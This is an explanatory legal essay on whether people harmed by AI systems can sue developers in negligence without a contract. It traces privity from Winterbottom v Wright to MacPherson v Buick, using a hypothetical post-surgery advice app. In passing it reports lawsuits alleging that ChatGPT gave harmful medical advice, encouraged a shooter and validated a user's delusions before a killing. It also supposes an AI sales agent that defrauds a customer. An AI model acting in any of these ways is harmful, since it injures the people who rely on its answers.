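# Can People Harmed by an AI System Sue Its Developer in Negligence Without a Contract?

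## Negligence, privity and the chain from AI developer to user

Negligence is a civil claim under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury, for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. A person can now bring it against a company with which they have no contract. After the English case of Winterbottom v Wright (1842), a person usually could not sue the maker of a carelessly made product without privity, the relation between the parties to a contract. New York's highest court dropped this requirement in MacPherson v Buick (1916), which concerned a car that the injured owner had bought from a dealer. Companies that train AI models also reach much of the public through other businesses, so courts again have to decide when a maker is liable to a person at the other end of a chain of contracts.

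In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a language model and sells access to it. A software company builds the model into an app that answers patients' questions after surgery, and a clinic buys the app. A few days after a knee operation, one of the clinic's patients tells the app that their calf is swollen and sore. The app replies that some swelling is normal and suggests rest. The cause is a blood clot, which travels to the patient's lungs.

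The developer has a contract with the software company, the software company has one with the clinic, and the clinic has one with the patient. If the app showed a page of terms at sign-up, the patient may also have a contract with the software company. The patient has no contract with the developer.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* lets a business customer build OpenAI's models into its own application and offer it to end users, but makes the customer responsible for their activity. The customer alone must judge whether the output is accurate and suits the purpose, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to the application. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are similar, but the customer's indemnity covers only claims about input data and about uses that break Anthropic's rules. Both companies cap most of what either side can recover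 from the other at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's cap expressly extends to negligence.

The patient did not sign these contracts, so the caps do not limit the patient's claim. But a developer that loses to the patient may be able to use the contracts to recover the money from the software company, if that company can pay. OpenAI's agreement also denies third parties any "right or cause of action, contractual or otherwise" under it. That keeps the patient from suing on the agreement itself, but two companies cannot abolish a duty that one of them owes to a stranger by agreeing between themselves that it does not exist. Their contract can still matter as evidence of who took on which job. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court in Sampson v HeartWise held that a software developer owed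 no duty over diagnoses because its license left them to the clinic.

### What the patient has to prove

The plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is of a kind that courts compensate. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists these four elements, but some lawyers count five because causation has two parts.

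Under the old privity rule, a defendant owed no duty of care to people outside the contract. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a much wider duty today, owed by a company to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A contract can sometimes narrow that duty but does not create it. Defendants in ordinary cases seldom contest duty, according to the law professor Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), though some courts might accept that a developer owes nothing to distant victims whom it could not have foreseen at release. The clinic's patient does not seem to be such a victim. OpenAI, for instance, offers business customers a separate healthcare addendum, and a company that does so would struggle to argue that it did not foresee patients being affected.

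A developer breaches its duty of care if it fails to do what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. Choi writes that following industry practice is no defense if the whole industry lags behind, but that a developer need not adopt cutting-edge research not yet established in practice. So the patient's lawyers would want to know whether the developer tested the model on medical questions, how often it missed warning signs, and whether the developer told its customers. They would put similar questions to the software company and the clinic. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025), a retired judge's essay, gives examples of how a deployer (the business or institution that puts a model into a service and offers it to people) can itself be careless, such as by choosing a system unfit for the task or letting it run without enough human oversight.

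The patient's practical problem is that the developer holds the evidence about testing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes easing this by letting a plaintiff reach the jury on proof that the model clearly malfunctioned, with no further evidence of carelessness. Courts would have to adopt this rule, and even then a reply that some swelling is normal might not count as a clear malfunction, because it is true of most swollen knees.

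To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care. This means showing that better testing would have changed the app's reply, and that a different reply would have sent the patient to hospital in time. The patient must also show proximate cause, meaning that the link between the carelessness and the injury is direct and foreseeable enough to justify liability. The developer has a decent argument against proximate cause if the software company retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently from the original. Choi thinks it is a poor argument to say that the model acted unpredictably and so broke the chain of causation, because the plaintiff's complaint is that the developer released a volatile system without proper controls.

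Damage is easy to establish in this example because a clot in the lungs is a bodily injury. If the app had instead misquoted the price of a scan and the patient had overpaid, the harm would be pure economic loss, meaning loss that does not come from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts usually refuse to compensate such loss in negligence, and they are also reluctant to compensate emotional harm on its own. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black-hole" in which a customer defrauded by a carelessly released AI sales agent cannot recover from the developer under existing negligence doctrine, because the developer owed the customer no duty.

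### Contract, negligence and strict product liability

A plaintiff suing in contract must show that the other side broke a promise, but need not prove carelessness and can recover for lost money alone. With some exceptions, only the parties to the promise can sue on it, so our patient might have a contract claim against the clinic but has almost no prospect of one against the developer. The closest alternative is breach of warranty, a claim that what was sold fell short of the quality that the seller promised or that the law reads into the sale. Some states let certain people other than the buyer bring this claim.

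Strict product liability makes a seller liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness, even to someone who did not buy it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant sells such products commercially and sold this one, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Two parts of that test are hard to apply to a language model. It is uncertain whether a model is a product, since Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. The test also assumes a moment of sale, but OpenAI's agreement allows it to update its services periodically, so the model that answered the patient may not be the one that the software company first signed up for. Strict liability is also less strict than its name suggests. Choi points out that courts now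 decide most product liability questions by tests of reasonableness that look a good deal like negligence.

Plaintiffs usually plead several of these claims together. Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty as the main claims in product cases. American procedure allows a plaintiff to plead alternative claims, even inconsistent ones, and the claims fail for different reasons. A judge who decides that the model is a service will dismiss the strict liability claim but let the negligence claim proceed. A jury may find the product defective even if it finds that the developer was careful. The warranty claim fails if the state requires a contract with the developer and the plaintiff has none. On Ramakrishnan's reading, ordinary negligence is the only tort claim that clearly applies to AI developers under existing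 law.

### What an early ruling decides

Most rulings on AI developers so far have been on motions to dismiss, which California state courts call demurrers. The judge hears no witnesses, assumes the alleged facts are true, and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy on those facts. If the judge denies the motion, the case goes on to discovery, in which each side has to hand over documents, and perhaps later to trial. A denial does not establish that the model produced the messages in the complaint, that the developer was careless, or that any carelessness caused the harm. If the judge grants the motion, the plaintiff can often amend the complaint and try again.

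These rulings are most informative about duty. In most states the judge decides whether a duty exists, while breach and causation normally go to the jury, so an early motion is a natural place to argue that a developer owes no duty to someone outside the contract. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no duty to warn and could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge can rule on the duty to warn right away, but what OpenAI could have known depends at least partly on facts, and at this stage the court accepts the complaint's version of them.

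A ruling's weight also depends on which court issued it. A trial judge's ruling binds the parties to that case, but other trial judges are free to disagree with it. An appellate decision binds the trial courts beneath it, and a state's supreme court has the last word on that state's tort law. Many AI suits are heard in federal court because the parties come from different states. Federal judges in these cases apply state tort law and, where the state's supreme court has not ruled, predict what it would decide. State courts need not follow the prediction. Garcia v Character Technologies (2025), the best-known AI ruling of this kind, is a federal trial judge's order on motions to dismiss. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so it remains one judge's view of the plaintiff's allegations.

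### Fifty bodies of law

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The same model, under the same contract, can therefore expose its developer to liability in one state and not in another. OpenAI's agreement selects California law for most customers, but that choice does not bind a patient who never signed it, and the law of the state where the injury happened will often apply. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on whether developers are liable when a third party uses a model to cause harm, as states already do on gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

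States also differ on how to divide fault. Suppose a jury puts 50 percent of the fault on the clinic, 30 percent on the developer and 20 percent on the patient, who ignored two days of worsening pain. In most states the patient recovers a reduced sum, but in the few that keep the old rule of contributory negligence, the patient recovers nothing. Under a 2026 Colorado law summarized in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, courts divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination suits. Elsewhere judges have little guidance. *Acting with AI* (2026) rightly notes that general foreseeability can show that some duty exists without showing how to split the fault along a chain.

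### Three kinds of claimant

Some people who sue developers are direct subscribers, who accepted the developer's terms and so can plead both contract and negligence. The pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* used ChatGPT directly. He alleges that its medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, the same injury as our patient's. Privity is no obstacle for subscribers, but the contract can work against them because its terms may send disputes to arbitration or limit damages. A court then has to decide whether those limits hold when the loss is a bodily injury.

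The clinic's patient is an end user of a model supplied through a deployer. Like MacPherson, who bought his Buick from a dealer, the patient has no agreement with the developer. The hard questions here are how much the deployer changed the model, what it promised to check, and whether the developer could reasonably rely on it to do the checking.

Some claimants never used the system at all. The Florida State suit concerns the shooter's use of ChatGPT, and Ramakrishnan cites another suit alleging that ChatGPT validated a user's delusions about his mother before he killed her. Such claimants have no contract with anyone in the chain, but their main problem is usually that courts are reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate wrong. Courts tend to treat the wrongdoer's act as cutting off the developer's liability unless the developer could have foreseen that act.

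A non-user can also be harmed without a crime. If the surgeon had typed the question about the swollen calf, the patient would have been a non-user who received the model's answer through a professional with a separate duty to get the diagnosis right.

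## Winterbottom v Wright (1842) and the exceptions that followed

Lawyers usually cite the Court of Exchequer's decision in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) for the old privity rule. The case arose from the breakdown of an English mail coach. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach for the route between Hartford, in Cheshire, and Holyhead, and to keep it in safe repair. Nathaniel Atkinson and his partners had separately contracted with the Postmaster-General to provide horses and coachmen, and their contract barred them from using any other coach. On 8 August 1840, Winterbottom was driving for Atkinson when the coach gave way because of hidden defects and threw him from his seat, laming him for life.

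Winterbottom had no contract with Wright, so he sued him for negligence. In his declaration, the written statement of his claim, Winterbottom alleged that Wright's contract with the Postmaster-General gave Wright the "sole and exclusive duty" of repairing the coach. He also alleged that he had taken the job trusting in that contract and had no means of knowing that the coach was unsafe. The court ruled against Winterbottom on the declaration alone, as an American judge might now on a motion to dismiss, so it never decided whether Wright had neglected the coach.

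### Why the driver lost

Wright's lawyer argued that if a man could sue someone three contracts removed from him, he could sue someone any number of contracts removed. He said every victim of the recent railway accident at Versailles might then sue the maker of the defective axle. If a ship's chain cable broke and the ship ran aground, everyone who was injured or lost property might sue the cable's manufacturer, and perhaps every seller of the iron.

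Lord Abinger, the chief judge, agreed. He feared "an infinity of actions", because if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by. Unless the court confined such contracts to the people who made them, he foresaw "the most absurd and outrageous consequences, to which I can see no limit". Baron Alderson, another of the judges, thought that once the court went one step beyond the contract there was "no reason why we should not go fifty". Abinger also gave the less famous reason that Wright might have satisfied the Postmaster-General and settled his accounts, and a suit by someone outside the contract could then reopen the whole matter.

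Baron Rolfe relied on the narrower ground that the only duty Winterbottom had alleged came from Wright's contract, and Wright owed that duty only to the Postmaster-General. Rolfe conceded that this was hard on the driver, who might have no remedy against anyone. Alderson answered that Winterbottom could have made himself a party to the contract, though this was hardly realistic for a hired coachman.

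Winterbottom's lawyer had one helpful precedent, Langridge v Levy (1837). A dealer had sold a gun to a father for his son's use after falsely vouching for it, and the son recovered damages after it burst. Alderson attributed that result to the dealer's fraud and found no allegation of fraud in Winterbottom's declaration. Abinger distinguished the case because the father had bought the gun for the son, who was in substance the real party to the bargain.

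### A narrow decision and its broad reading

Lawyers have disagreed ever since about what the court decided. On the broad reading, a maker or supplier owes no duty of care to anyone outside its contract. On the narrow reading, a person cannot sue for breach of a promise made to someone else. On that reading, the court did not need to decide whether Wright owed the driver any other duty, because the driver had not alleged one.

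The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, split over the scope of Winterbottom in 1932 in *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson*, a woman's claim against the manufacturer of a ginger beer she had not bought herself. Lord Buckmaster, who would have rejected the claim, read Winterbottom as protecting the maker of any article, however carelessly built, against suits by people outside the contract. Lord Atkin, in the majority, pointed out that Winterbottom was decided on the pleadings, so later judges could tell exactly what the issue had been. He concluded that the contract to repair the coach had created no duty to the driver, which left room for duties that did not depend on a contract.

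Atkin's account better describes what the court had to decide, since Winterbottom did base Wright's duty entirely on the contract. But Abinger and Alderson clearly had a broader concern, and their warnings would apply however a driver worded his claim. The legal historian Vernon Palmer has suggested another explanation, which the law professor Alexandra Lahav summarizes in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* (2023). On Palmer's account, the judges wanted to stop people from bringing contract and tort claims over the same events, and privity became a separate limit on tort only later.

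The broad reading took hold partly because Abinger's reason was easy to reuse. His fear of endless suits could apply to a lamp or a threshing machine as well as to a coach, while Rolfe's point depended on one man's pleadings. Treatise writers gave the case a prominent place, and manufacturers had good reason to cite it, since it could end a suit before a court considered whether they had been careless. *The Myths of Macpherson* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2016) reports that the twentieth-century torts scholar William Prosser treated Winterbottom as a policy limit on manufacturers' total liability. *The Development of Privity of Contract as the Common Law Standard*, a student article by Sugarman, goes further and argues that judges adopted privity to shield manufacturers from the legal consequences of industrialization. American courts rejected the defense too often for this to explain the law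 as a whole, though it may describe some judges.

### Poison, a wheel and a boiler

New York's highest court made the best-known exception in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852). Winchester, a dealer in vegetable medicines in New York City, sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, mislabeled as extract of dandelion, a harmless remedy. A city druggist named Aspinwall bought the jar and resold it to Foord, a druggist in upstate Cazenovia, whose shop sold some of the contents to the family of Mary Ann Thomas. She took a dose and nearly died.

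Winchester argued that he was a remote seller with no connection to her and that the druggists were at fault, but the court upheld the verdict against him. Chief Judge Ruggles reasoned that Winchester's duty arose from the dangers of his trade, not from his contract with Aspinwall. Aspinwall was a dealer and unlikely to take the medicine himself, so the harm was bound to fall on a later user. Ruggles also refused to let Winchester blame Foord for trusting the label, because Foord owed Winchester no duty to check it.

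But Ruggles kept the general rule. If A builds a wagon with gross carelessness and sells it to B, who sells it to C, who hires it out to D, then D cannot sue A when it overturns. Ruggles thought a badly built wagon did not put life in imminent danger as mislabeled poison did. He said Winterbottom was decided on this ground, and that Rolfe had stated it best. He applied Rolfe's reasoning to a manufacturer's ordinary sales, which turned a point about one driver's pleadings into something close to a general bar on suits by people who had no contract with the manufacturer.

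*Loop v. Litchfield* (1870), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, concerned a flawed cast-iron balance wheel. The makers showed the defect to the buyer, Collister, who used the wheel for five years. A neighbor, Jeremiah Loop, then took it over for his own work, and it flew apart and killed him. The administrators of his estate argued that a flawed wheel was a dangerous instrument, like poison. The court disagreed, reasoning that poison, gunpowder and loaded guns are dangerous by nature, while a wheel becomes dangerous only if it is weak or overworked. The judge said the same was true of "the common chair in which we sit". There was also evidence that Loop knew of the flaw and lacked permission to use the wheel, but the court said it would have reached the same result without that evidence.

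The New York Court of Appeals' *Losee v. Clute* (1873) took this further. The Clutes made a steam boiler for the Saratoga Paper Company, knowing that it would stand close to houses and shops. About three months after delivery, it exploded and damaged a neighbor's property. There was evidence that the Clutes had used poor iron and built the boiler badly. The court still held that they owed the neighbor no duty, because the company had tested the boiler, accepted it and taken sole control of it. AI developers could make a similar argument if their contracts, like OpenAI's, leave the business customer to judge whether the output suits its purpose. *Losee* is hard to reconcile with *Thomas*, where the druggist's failure to test the medicine did not excuse Winchester. One difference is that the druggist, reading a false label, had no reason to check, while the paper company had inspected the boiler.

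### The scaffold, the thresher and the coffee urn

In *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), Kings County, New York, hired a painter named Smith to paint a courthouse dome. Smith knew nothing about building scaffolds, so he paid a builder named Stevenson to put up one 90 feet high. Part of it broke under an ordinary load, and one of Smith's workmen died. The New York Court of Appeals found enough evidence of bad construction to send the case to a jury. It held that Stevenson could be liable although his only contract was with Smith, because he had built the scaffold for Smith's men to stand on and a fall from a great height was the natural result of building it badly.

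A scaffold is no more dangerous by nature than a chair, so the reasoning in Loop should have protected Stevenson. But the court in Devlin had in effect replaced the test in Loop, whether the object was dangerous in itself, with whether it would be dangerous if someone made it carelessly. Courts kept using the phrase "imminently dangerous" for both tests.

Federal judges were more cautious. In the Eighth Circuit's *Huset v. J. I. Case Threshing Mach. Co.* (1903), a farm worker lost his leg in a threshing machine that the manufacturer had supplied to his employer. He was walking on the metal cover over the cylinder, as the machine's operators had to do, when it collapsed. Judge Sanborn called the privity rule settled throughout the English-speaking world, and dismissed Devlin and a Minnesota decision about a stepladder as isolated departures from it. He then listed three exceptions. The first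 covered carelessness with things meant to preserve, destroy or affect human life, such as medicines. The second covered owners who invite people to use a defective appliance on their premises. The third covered sellers who knew that an article was dangerous and passed it on without saying so.

Huset had alleged that the company knew about the cover and hid the defect, so his claim fell under the exception for known dangers and the court let it proceed. Sanborn added that this knowledge was "perhaps improbable", and that if Huset could not prove it at trial, he would lose under the general rule.

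In Statler v Ray (1909), a large steam coffee urn exploded in a restaurant, killing one person and injuring several others, including the plaintiff, who worked there and had bought nothing from the manufacturer. The New York Court of Appeals held that the manufacturer could be liable to him because an urn of this kind was likely to endanger many people if it was badly built. In 1908 the state's intermediate court, the Appellate Division, had compared the urn to a steam boiler. That comparison made the result hard to reconcile with Losee, where the maker of an actual steam boiler had owed the neighbors nothing. The Appellate Division also had to distinguish its earlier ruling for the maker of a farm roller. It explained that the roller could injure only one person, while scaffolds and elevators could injure many.

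### Two car cases

By this time it was difficult to say what made an article dangerous enough. A 1904 Harvard Law Review note, which Lahav quotes, said it was hard to see why a flywheel or a steam boiler was "intrinsically safer than a scaffolding". Judges soon faced the same problem with cars. In Olds Motor Works v Shaffer (1911), a seat fixed to the back of a car came off and threw out the passenger, Lucy Shaffer. Kentucky's highest court held that she could sue the manufacturer, because many people rode in cars and defects in them were likely to cause injury.

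In Cadillac v Johnson (1915), a case about a car with a defective wooden wheel, a federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion. It held that the maker of an article that is dangerous only if badly made is not liable to third parties, except for fraud or wilful injury. The court focused on whether cars are dangerous by nature, whereas the Kentucky court had considered what a defective car would do to the people in it. Each court could find support in earlier cases. The following year, New York's highest court decided another case about a wooden car wheel, MacPherson v Buick, in which Judge Cardozo drew on Thomas, Devlin and Statler.

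### How strong the rule really was

Lahav argues that the exceptions were in fact the rule. She searched state court reports from before 1916 and found 110 cases that mention Winterbottom and 194 that mention Thomas. Only 25 of the 110 concerned anything like a product. By her account, courts let the injured person's claim proceed in 14 of those and rejected it in 11, mostly because of privity. She finds that, outside the workplace, courts rejected the manufacturer's privity defense in every case about mass-produced goods. The cases defendants won were usually about building work or specialized equipment.

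This is good evidence that ordinary buyers of medicine or soap were not barred from suing, and it suggests that Sanborn exaggerated when he described a uniform rule. It is weaker evidence about machines, because a search for cases that mention Winterbottom will miss Losee, where the court rejected the neighbor's claim without citing Winterbottom. Lahav also did not systematically study the federal courts, which decided Huset and Cadillac.

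Her finding about services may matter more for AI. Many of the remaining cases concerned title searches, wills and telegrams, and courts usually did require privity in those. Whether a model is a product or a service remains unsettled, and this history gives developers some reason to prefer "service", even in a negligence case.

### The fear of unlimited suits

American courts used foreseeability to limit liability, which Alderson had assumed only a contract requirement could do. In Hasbrouck v Armour (1909), a man badly hurt his hand on a needle inside a bar of soap bought from a shop. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the manufacturer owed a duty to the public but rejected his claim, because nobody would expect a needle in the soap to cause such an injury. Liability is also limited because plaintiffs must prove carelessness and causation, and many cannot.

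Samples of court filings from two California counties in 1890, and from Boston between 1880 and 1900, contain almost no product injury suits, although Lahav warns that the samples are small. They suggest that letting strangers to the contract sue was not enough to produce Abinger's "infinity of actions" in the nineteenth century. They cannot show whether it would be enough in a period when lawyers are cheaper or thousands of claimants can join one proceeding.

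It is also odd to treat a large number of potential victims as a reason against liability, because the careless person is then better protected the more people they endanger. In 1908, the Appellate Division instead treated the number of likely victims as a reason to hold the urn's maker responsible.

Still, the judges in Winterbottom had noticed a real difference between a supplier's customers and everyone else. A supplier can choose its customers and negotiate a price or a limit on damages with them, but it can't do this with strangers. Sanborn described manufacturers whose machines went to "the intelligent and the ignorant, the skillful and the incompetent", hundreds of miles from the factory. One mistake can cost such a company far more than it earned from the sale. The problem is worse for a widely used AI model because one flaw can reach all of its users at once, whereas a botched axle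 endangers only the people near one coach.

The argument is strongest for financial loss. A boiler explosion can injure only the people near it, but a broken ship's cable can cause losses to cargo owners, their customers and their lenders, most of whom were never in danger. Courts still usually refuse to compensate pure economic loss in negligence, so Abinger's worry still applies there, even though people without a contract can now sue over bodily injuries.

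Nineteenth-century courts had particular trouble with companies that served a whole city, and their decisions went both ways. In St Louis, a gas company had put up lampposts under a contract with the city, and one fell on someone. A Missouri court held in 1883 that any resident injured by the company's negligence with the lampposts could sue it. The company still won because the evidence showed that it had not been careless. A developer that supplies one model to thousands of businesses is closer to that gas company than to Wright with his mail coach in the number of strangers who depend on it.

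## MacPherson v Buick (1916)

On 25 July 1911, Donald MacPherson was driving a sick man, John Carr, to a hospital in Saratoga Springs, New York. Just outside the town, the car skidded slightly. As MacPherson steered back to his side of the road, he heard a smash. All twelve spokes of the left rear wheel had broken, and that corner of the car dropped to the ground. The car hit a telephone pole and swung around, leaving MacPherson injured under the rear axle.

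The car was a Buick Model 10, a small open car that could go fifty miles an hour. According to Sally Clarke's *Unmanageable Risks* (2010), MacPherson bought it in May 1910 from Close Brothers, a dealer in Schenectady. Close Brothers had bought the car from Buick, and Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company, whose factory in Flint, Michigan, was about a hundred yards from Buick's. MacPherson therefore had a contract only with the dealer, but he sued Buick for negligence.

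### Two trials

The judge at the first trial granted a nonsuit, ending the case after MacPherson's evidence without letting the jury decide it. The Appellate Division ordered a new trial. Betts explained in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1912) that Buick had built the car for busy streets and highways, where a collapsing wheel could hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's occupants. Justice Houghton agreed on the simpler ground that Buick had to do some reasonable testing of the wood, whoever made the wheel. MacPherson had shown that another car maker tested its wheels with hydraulic pressure.

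For the second trial, Buick sent a lawyer from Detroit and called the director of a testing laboratory at Purdue University and car and wheel makers from around the country. Buick claimed that MacPherson was driving at about thirty miles an hour when he hit loose gravel, and that the spokes broke only when the wheel struck the pole. MacPherson's side put the speed at about eight miles an hour, though the evidence at the first trial had been nearer fifteen. The jury believed MacPherson, and Wiki Law School's *MacPherson v. Buick* gives the judgment as $5,000.

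The Appellate Division upheld the verdict in 1914. According to Justice Kellogg, Buick's staff checked that the wheel ran true and had not been damaged in shipment, and they drove the finished car for several miles, taking sharp curves. But Buick employed no wood expert and never examined the wheel for strength. The wheel arrived with a coat of primer, which hid the grain that a woodworker would use to judge its quality.

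Many other car makers took no more care than Buick in 1909 and had no accidents, but Kellogg thought this proved only that they had been lucky. He pointed out that an ordinary man buying a pitchfork or an axe handle looks at the wood and feels its weight, even if the maker has a good name. If nobody could test a painted wheel, he added, it was negligent to buy wheels already painted. A deployer who says that a language model is impossible to inspect could expect a similar reply.

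Buick appealed to the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, which ruled for MacPherson by five votes to one on 14 March 1916. Four judges, including Benjamin Cardozo, supported Cardozo's opinion in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), while Judge Hogan agreed only with the result. A jury had already heard both sides and found that the wheel was defective and Buick was careless. Most AI rulings so far have come much earlier in the case, when courts take the plaintiff's allegations as true.

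### How Cardozo read the earlier cases

Cardozo had to decide whether Buick owed a duty of care "to any one but the immediate purchaser". MacPherson did not claim that Buick had known about the bad wood and hidden it, so he could not use the exception for fraud.

Cardozo began with Thomas v Winchester, a case about mislabeled poison, and took from it the principle that a seller who can foresee danger to someone has a duty to avoid it. The Thomas court had also said that the builder of a defective wagon would not be liable to a later user it injured. Cardozo set that example aside, saying that some of the case's illustrations "might be rejected to-day".

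Cardozo then had to deal with the cases that manufacturers had won. In Loop, the buyer of the flawed balance wheel had wanted a cheap article and accepted the risk. The wheel also lasted five years, so he thought the danger could hardly have been imminent. In Losee, the paper company had tested its boiler, and the manufacturer "knew that his own test was not the final one". Cardozo confined that decision to its special facts. In more recent cases, plaintiffs had won claims over a scaffold, a coffee urn and bottles of aerated water. None of these is meant to hurt anybody, which undermined Buick's argument that the exception covered only things like poisons, explosives and deadly weapons.

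He also relied on Heaven v Pender (1883), an English case in which Lord Esher said that anyone supplying goods for other people's use must take care if carelessness would obviously endanger the users. Esher excluded goods that someone would probably have a chance to examine before use. Cardozo admitted that Esher's fellow judges had not fully agreed with him, but adopted the underlying principles as New York law.

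### Danger, other users and "without new tests"

Cardozo concluded from these cases that a manufacturer must make a product carefully if negligent manufacture is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use the product "without new tests".

The danger has to be probable, because almost anything can cause an injury if it is defective and someone uses it in a certain way. The court considered how dangerous a product would be if its maker were careless, so it did not matter that a well-built car was reasonably safe. Buick had designed this car to go fifty miles an hour, and at that speed a weak wheel was almost certain to injure someone.

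The manufacturer must also know that people other than the buyer will normally share the danger. Buick plainly knew this, since the car had seats for three and the buyer was a dealer who meant to resell it. Cardozo observed that the dealer was the one person who almost certainly would not use the car, yet Buick argued that it had a duty to protect only the dealer. The developer in the clinic app example is in a similar position, because its customer is a software company and other people will ask the app about symptoms such as a swollen calf.

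The words "without new tests" made little difference to MacPherson's claim, because nobody expected him or Close Brothers to test the spokes. They also let Cardozo avoid overruling Losee, and they give a manufacturer a possible defense whenever a professional buyer comes between it and the user. But Cardozo's condition depends on what the manufacturer knows will happen. A clause like OpenAI's, which leaves customers to judge the output, is weak evidence that the developer expected testing if it knows that many customers never test the model, or that they can try only a tiny share of the conversations it will have.

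Cardozo added that knowledge of the danger and of the other users might not always be enough, because a court also has to consider how remote the manufacturer is from the injured person.

### A duty that comes from the law

In the most quoted part of the opinion, Cardozo rejected the idea that the duty to protect life and limb "grows out of contract and nothing else", and wrote of the obligation, "We have put its source in the law." A manufacturer therefore could not escape the duty by selling through a dealer.

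Cardozo compared Buick to the builder of the scaffold in Devlin to show that a duty to people outside the contract was nothing strange. The builder invited the painter's workmen to use the scaffold, and Buick invited the dealer's customers to drive the car. He also pointed out that a landlord who lets a tumbledown house is not normally liable to the tenant's guests, because the landlord can assume that the tenant will do the repairs. But someone who lets a building for immediate use as a place of public entertainment can foresee injury to the public and owes them a duty. An AI developer would prefer to be compared to the landlord of the house, with the deployer responsible for repairs. The place of entertainment is a closer comparison if the developer knows that the deployer will offer the model to the public almost unchanged.

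Cardozo pointed out that the defendant in Winterbottom, Wright, had not manufactured the coach and that the court had decided the case on the wording of the declaration.

Buying from Imperial, a reputable supplier, did not excuse Buick. Buick was "responsible for the finished product" and had to put the parts through ordinary and simple tests. Cardozo contrasted it with an employer who buys a tool for a worker. The employer is not in the business of making tools and can rely on the toolmaker's skill. In the clinic example, the software company is in Buick's position, while the clinic is more like the employer and has a better excuse for trusting its supplier.

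### Chief Judge Bartlett's dissent

Willard Bartlett, the court's chief judge, thought that his colleagues were extending liability further than any of their earlier decisions allowed. His best evidence was an example in Thomas, the case that Cardozo treated as the foundation of the law, in which a rider injured by a defective wagon could not sue its builder. MacPherson was in much the same position, except that his vehicle had an engine. The judges in Thomas had assumed that the rider could not sue, and they used the example to explain why poison was different. Cardozo kept the exception for dangerous things but dropped the wagon example, which had marked its limits.

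Bartlett also doubted that the car was especially dangerous. By MacPherson's own account it was going only eight miles an hour, and Bartlett thought a weak wheel was no more dangerous on a car at that speed than on a horse-drawn carriage. Unless the courts had been "all wrong on this question", he reasoned, the carriage's maker would owe nothing to a stranger to the sale. The trial judge had told the jury that an automobile is not inherently dangerous. Bartlett said the judges in Devlin must have regarded a ninety-foot scaffold as inherently dangerous, since they applied Thomas to it.

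Bartlett noted in dissent that Imperial had supplied Buick with eighty thousand wheels, and that none before this one had proved to be made of defective wood. He could cite Judge Sanborn's opinion in Huset, the recent ruling for Cadillac, and the English Court of Appeal's 1904 decision reaffirming Winterbottom. He thought that if the rule no longer suited modern life, the legislature should change it.

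Cardozo never really answered Bartlett's point in dissent that the maker of a horse-drawn carriage with the same defective wheel would not have been liable to anyone but the buyer. Bartlett's argument that the car was going only eight miles an hour is weaker, because a manufacturer has to decide how carefully to build a car before it knows how fast anyone will drive it. *Devlin v Smith*, which held that a scaffold builder could be liable for the death of a worker he had no contract with, is also a problem for Bartlett, since a well-built scaffold is no more inherently dangerous than a well-built car. And judges had made the privity rule, so it is not obvious that only a legislature could abolish it.

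Columbia Magazine's *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law* reports that the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn considered the result unfair to Buick on the facts but perfect for an economy of mass-produced goods. MacPherson had spent a year hauling heavy stones in the car, which may be a fair point in Buick's favor. The supplier's paint had also hidden the bad wood, but that is a poor excuse because, according to Kellogg, Buick could choose whether its wheels arrived primed, oiled or bare.

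### The company that made the wheel

Cardozo ruled only on the manufacturer of a finished product and left open whether an injured person could sue the maker of a component. His doubt was about causation, because a defective part will often hurt someone only if the manufacturer of the finished product also fails to inspect it. That failure is a separate cause of the injury, and it might make the component maker's negligence too remote for the user to sue over.

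An AI developer whose model sits inside another company's app is closer to Imperial than to Buick. If Cardozo's doubt had become a rule, the clinic's patient could sue the software company for failing to test the model but not the developer for training it badly. The analogy has limits because Imperial had nothing more to do with its wheel after delivery, while a developer that runs the model on its own servers produces every answer the patient reads.

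The Court of Appeals settled the point sixteen years later. Adeline Smith worked at her father's roadside soda stand, where a bottle of soda water exploded and blinded her in one eye. The Peerless Glass Company had made the bottle, and Minck Brothers had filled and sold it. The lower court held both companies liable, according to a Michigan Law Review summary, *Negligence* (1931). In the Court of Appeals' decision, *Smith v. Peerless Glass Co*, Crouch (1932) treated the filled bottle as an assembled product and the empty one as a component, so Minck was in the same position as Buick, and Peerless in the same position as the unnamed wheel maker.

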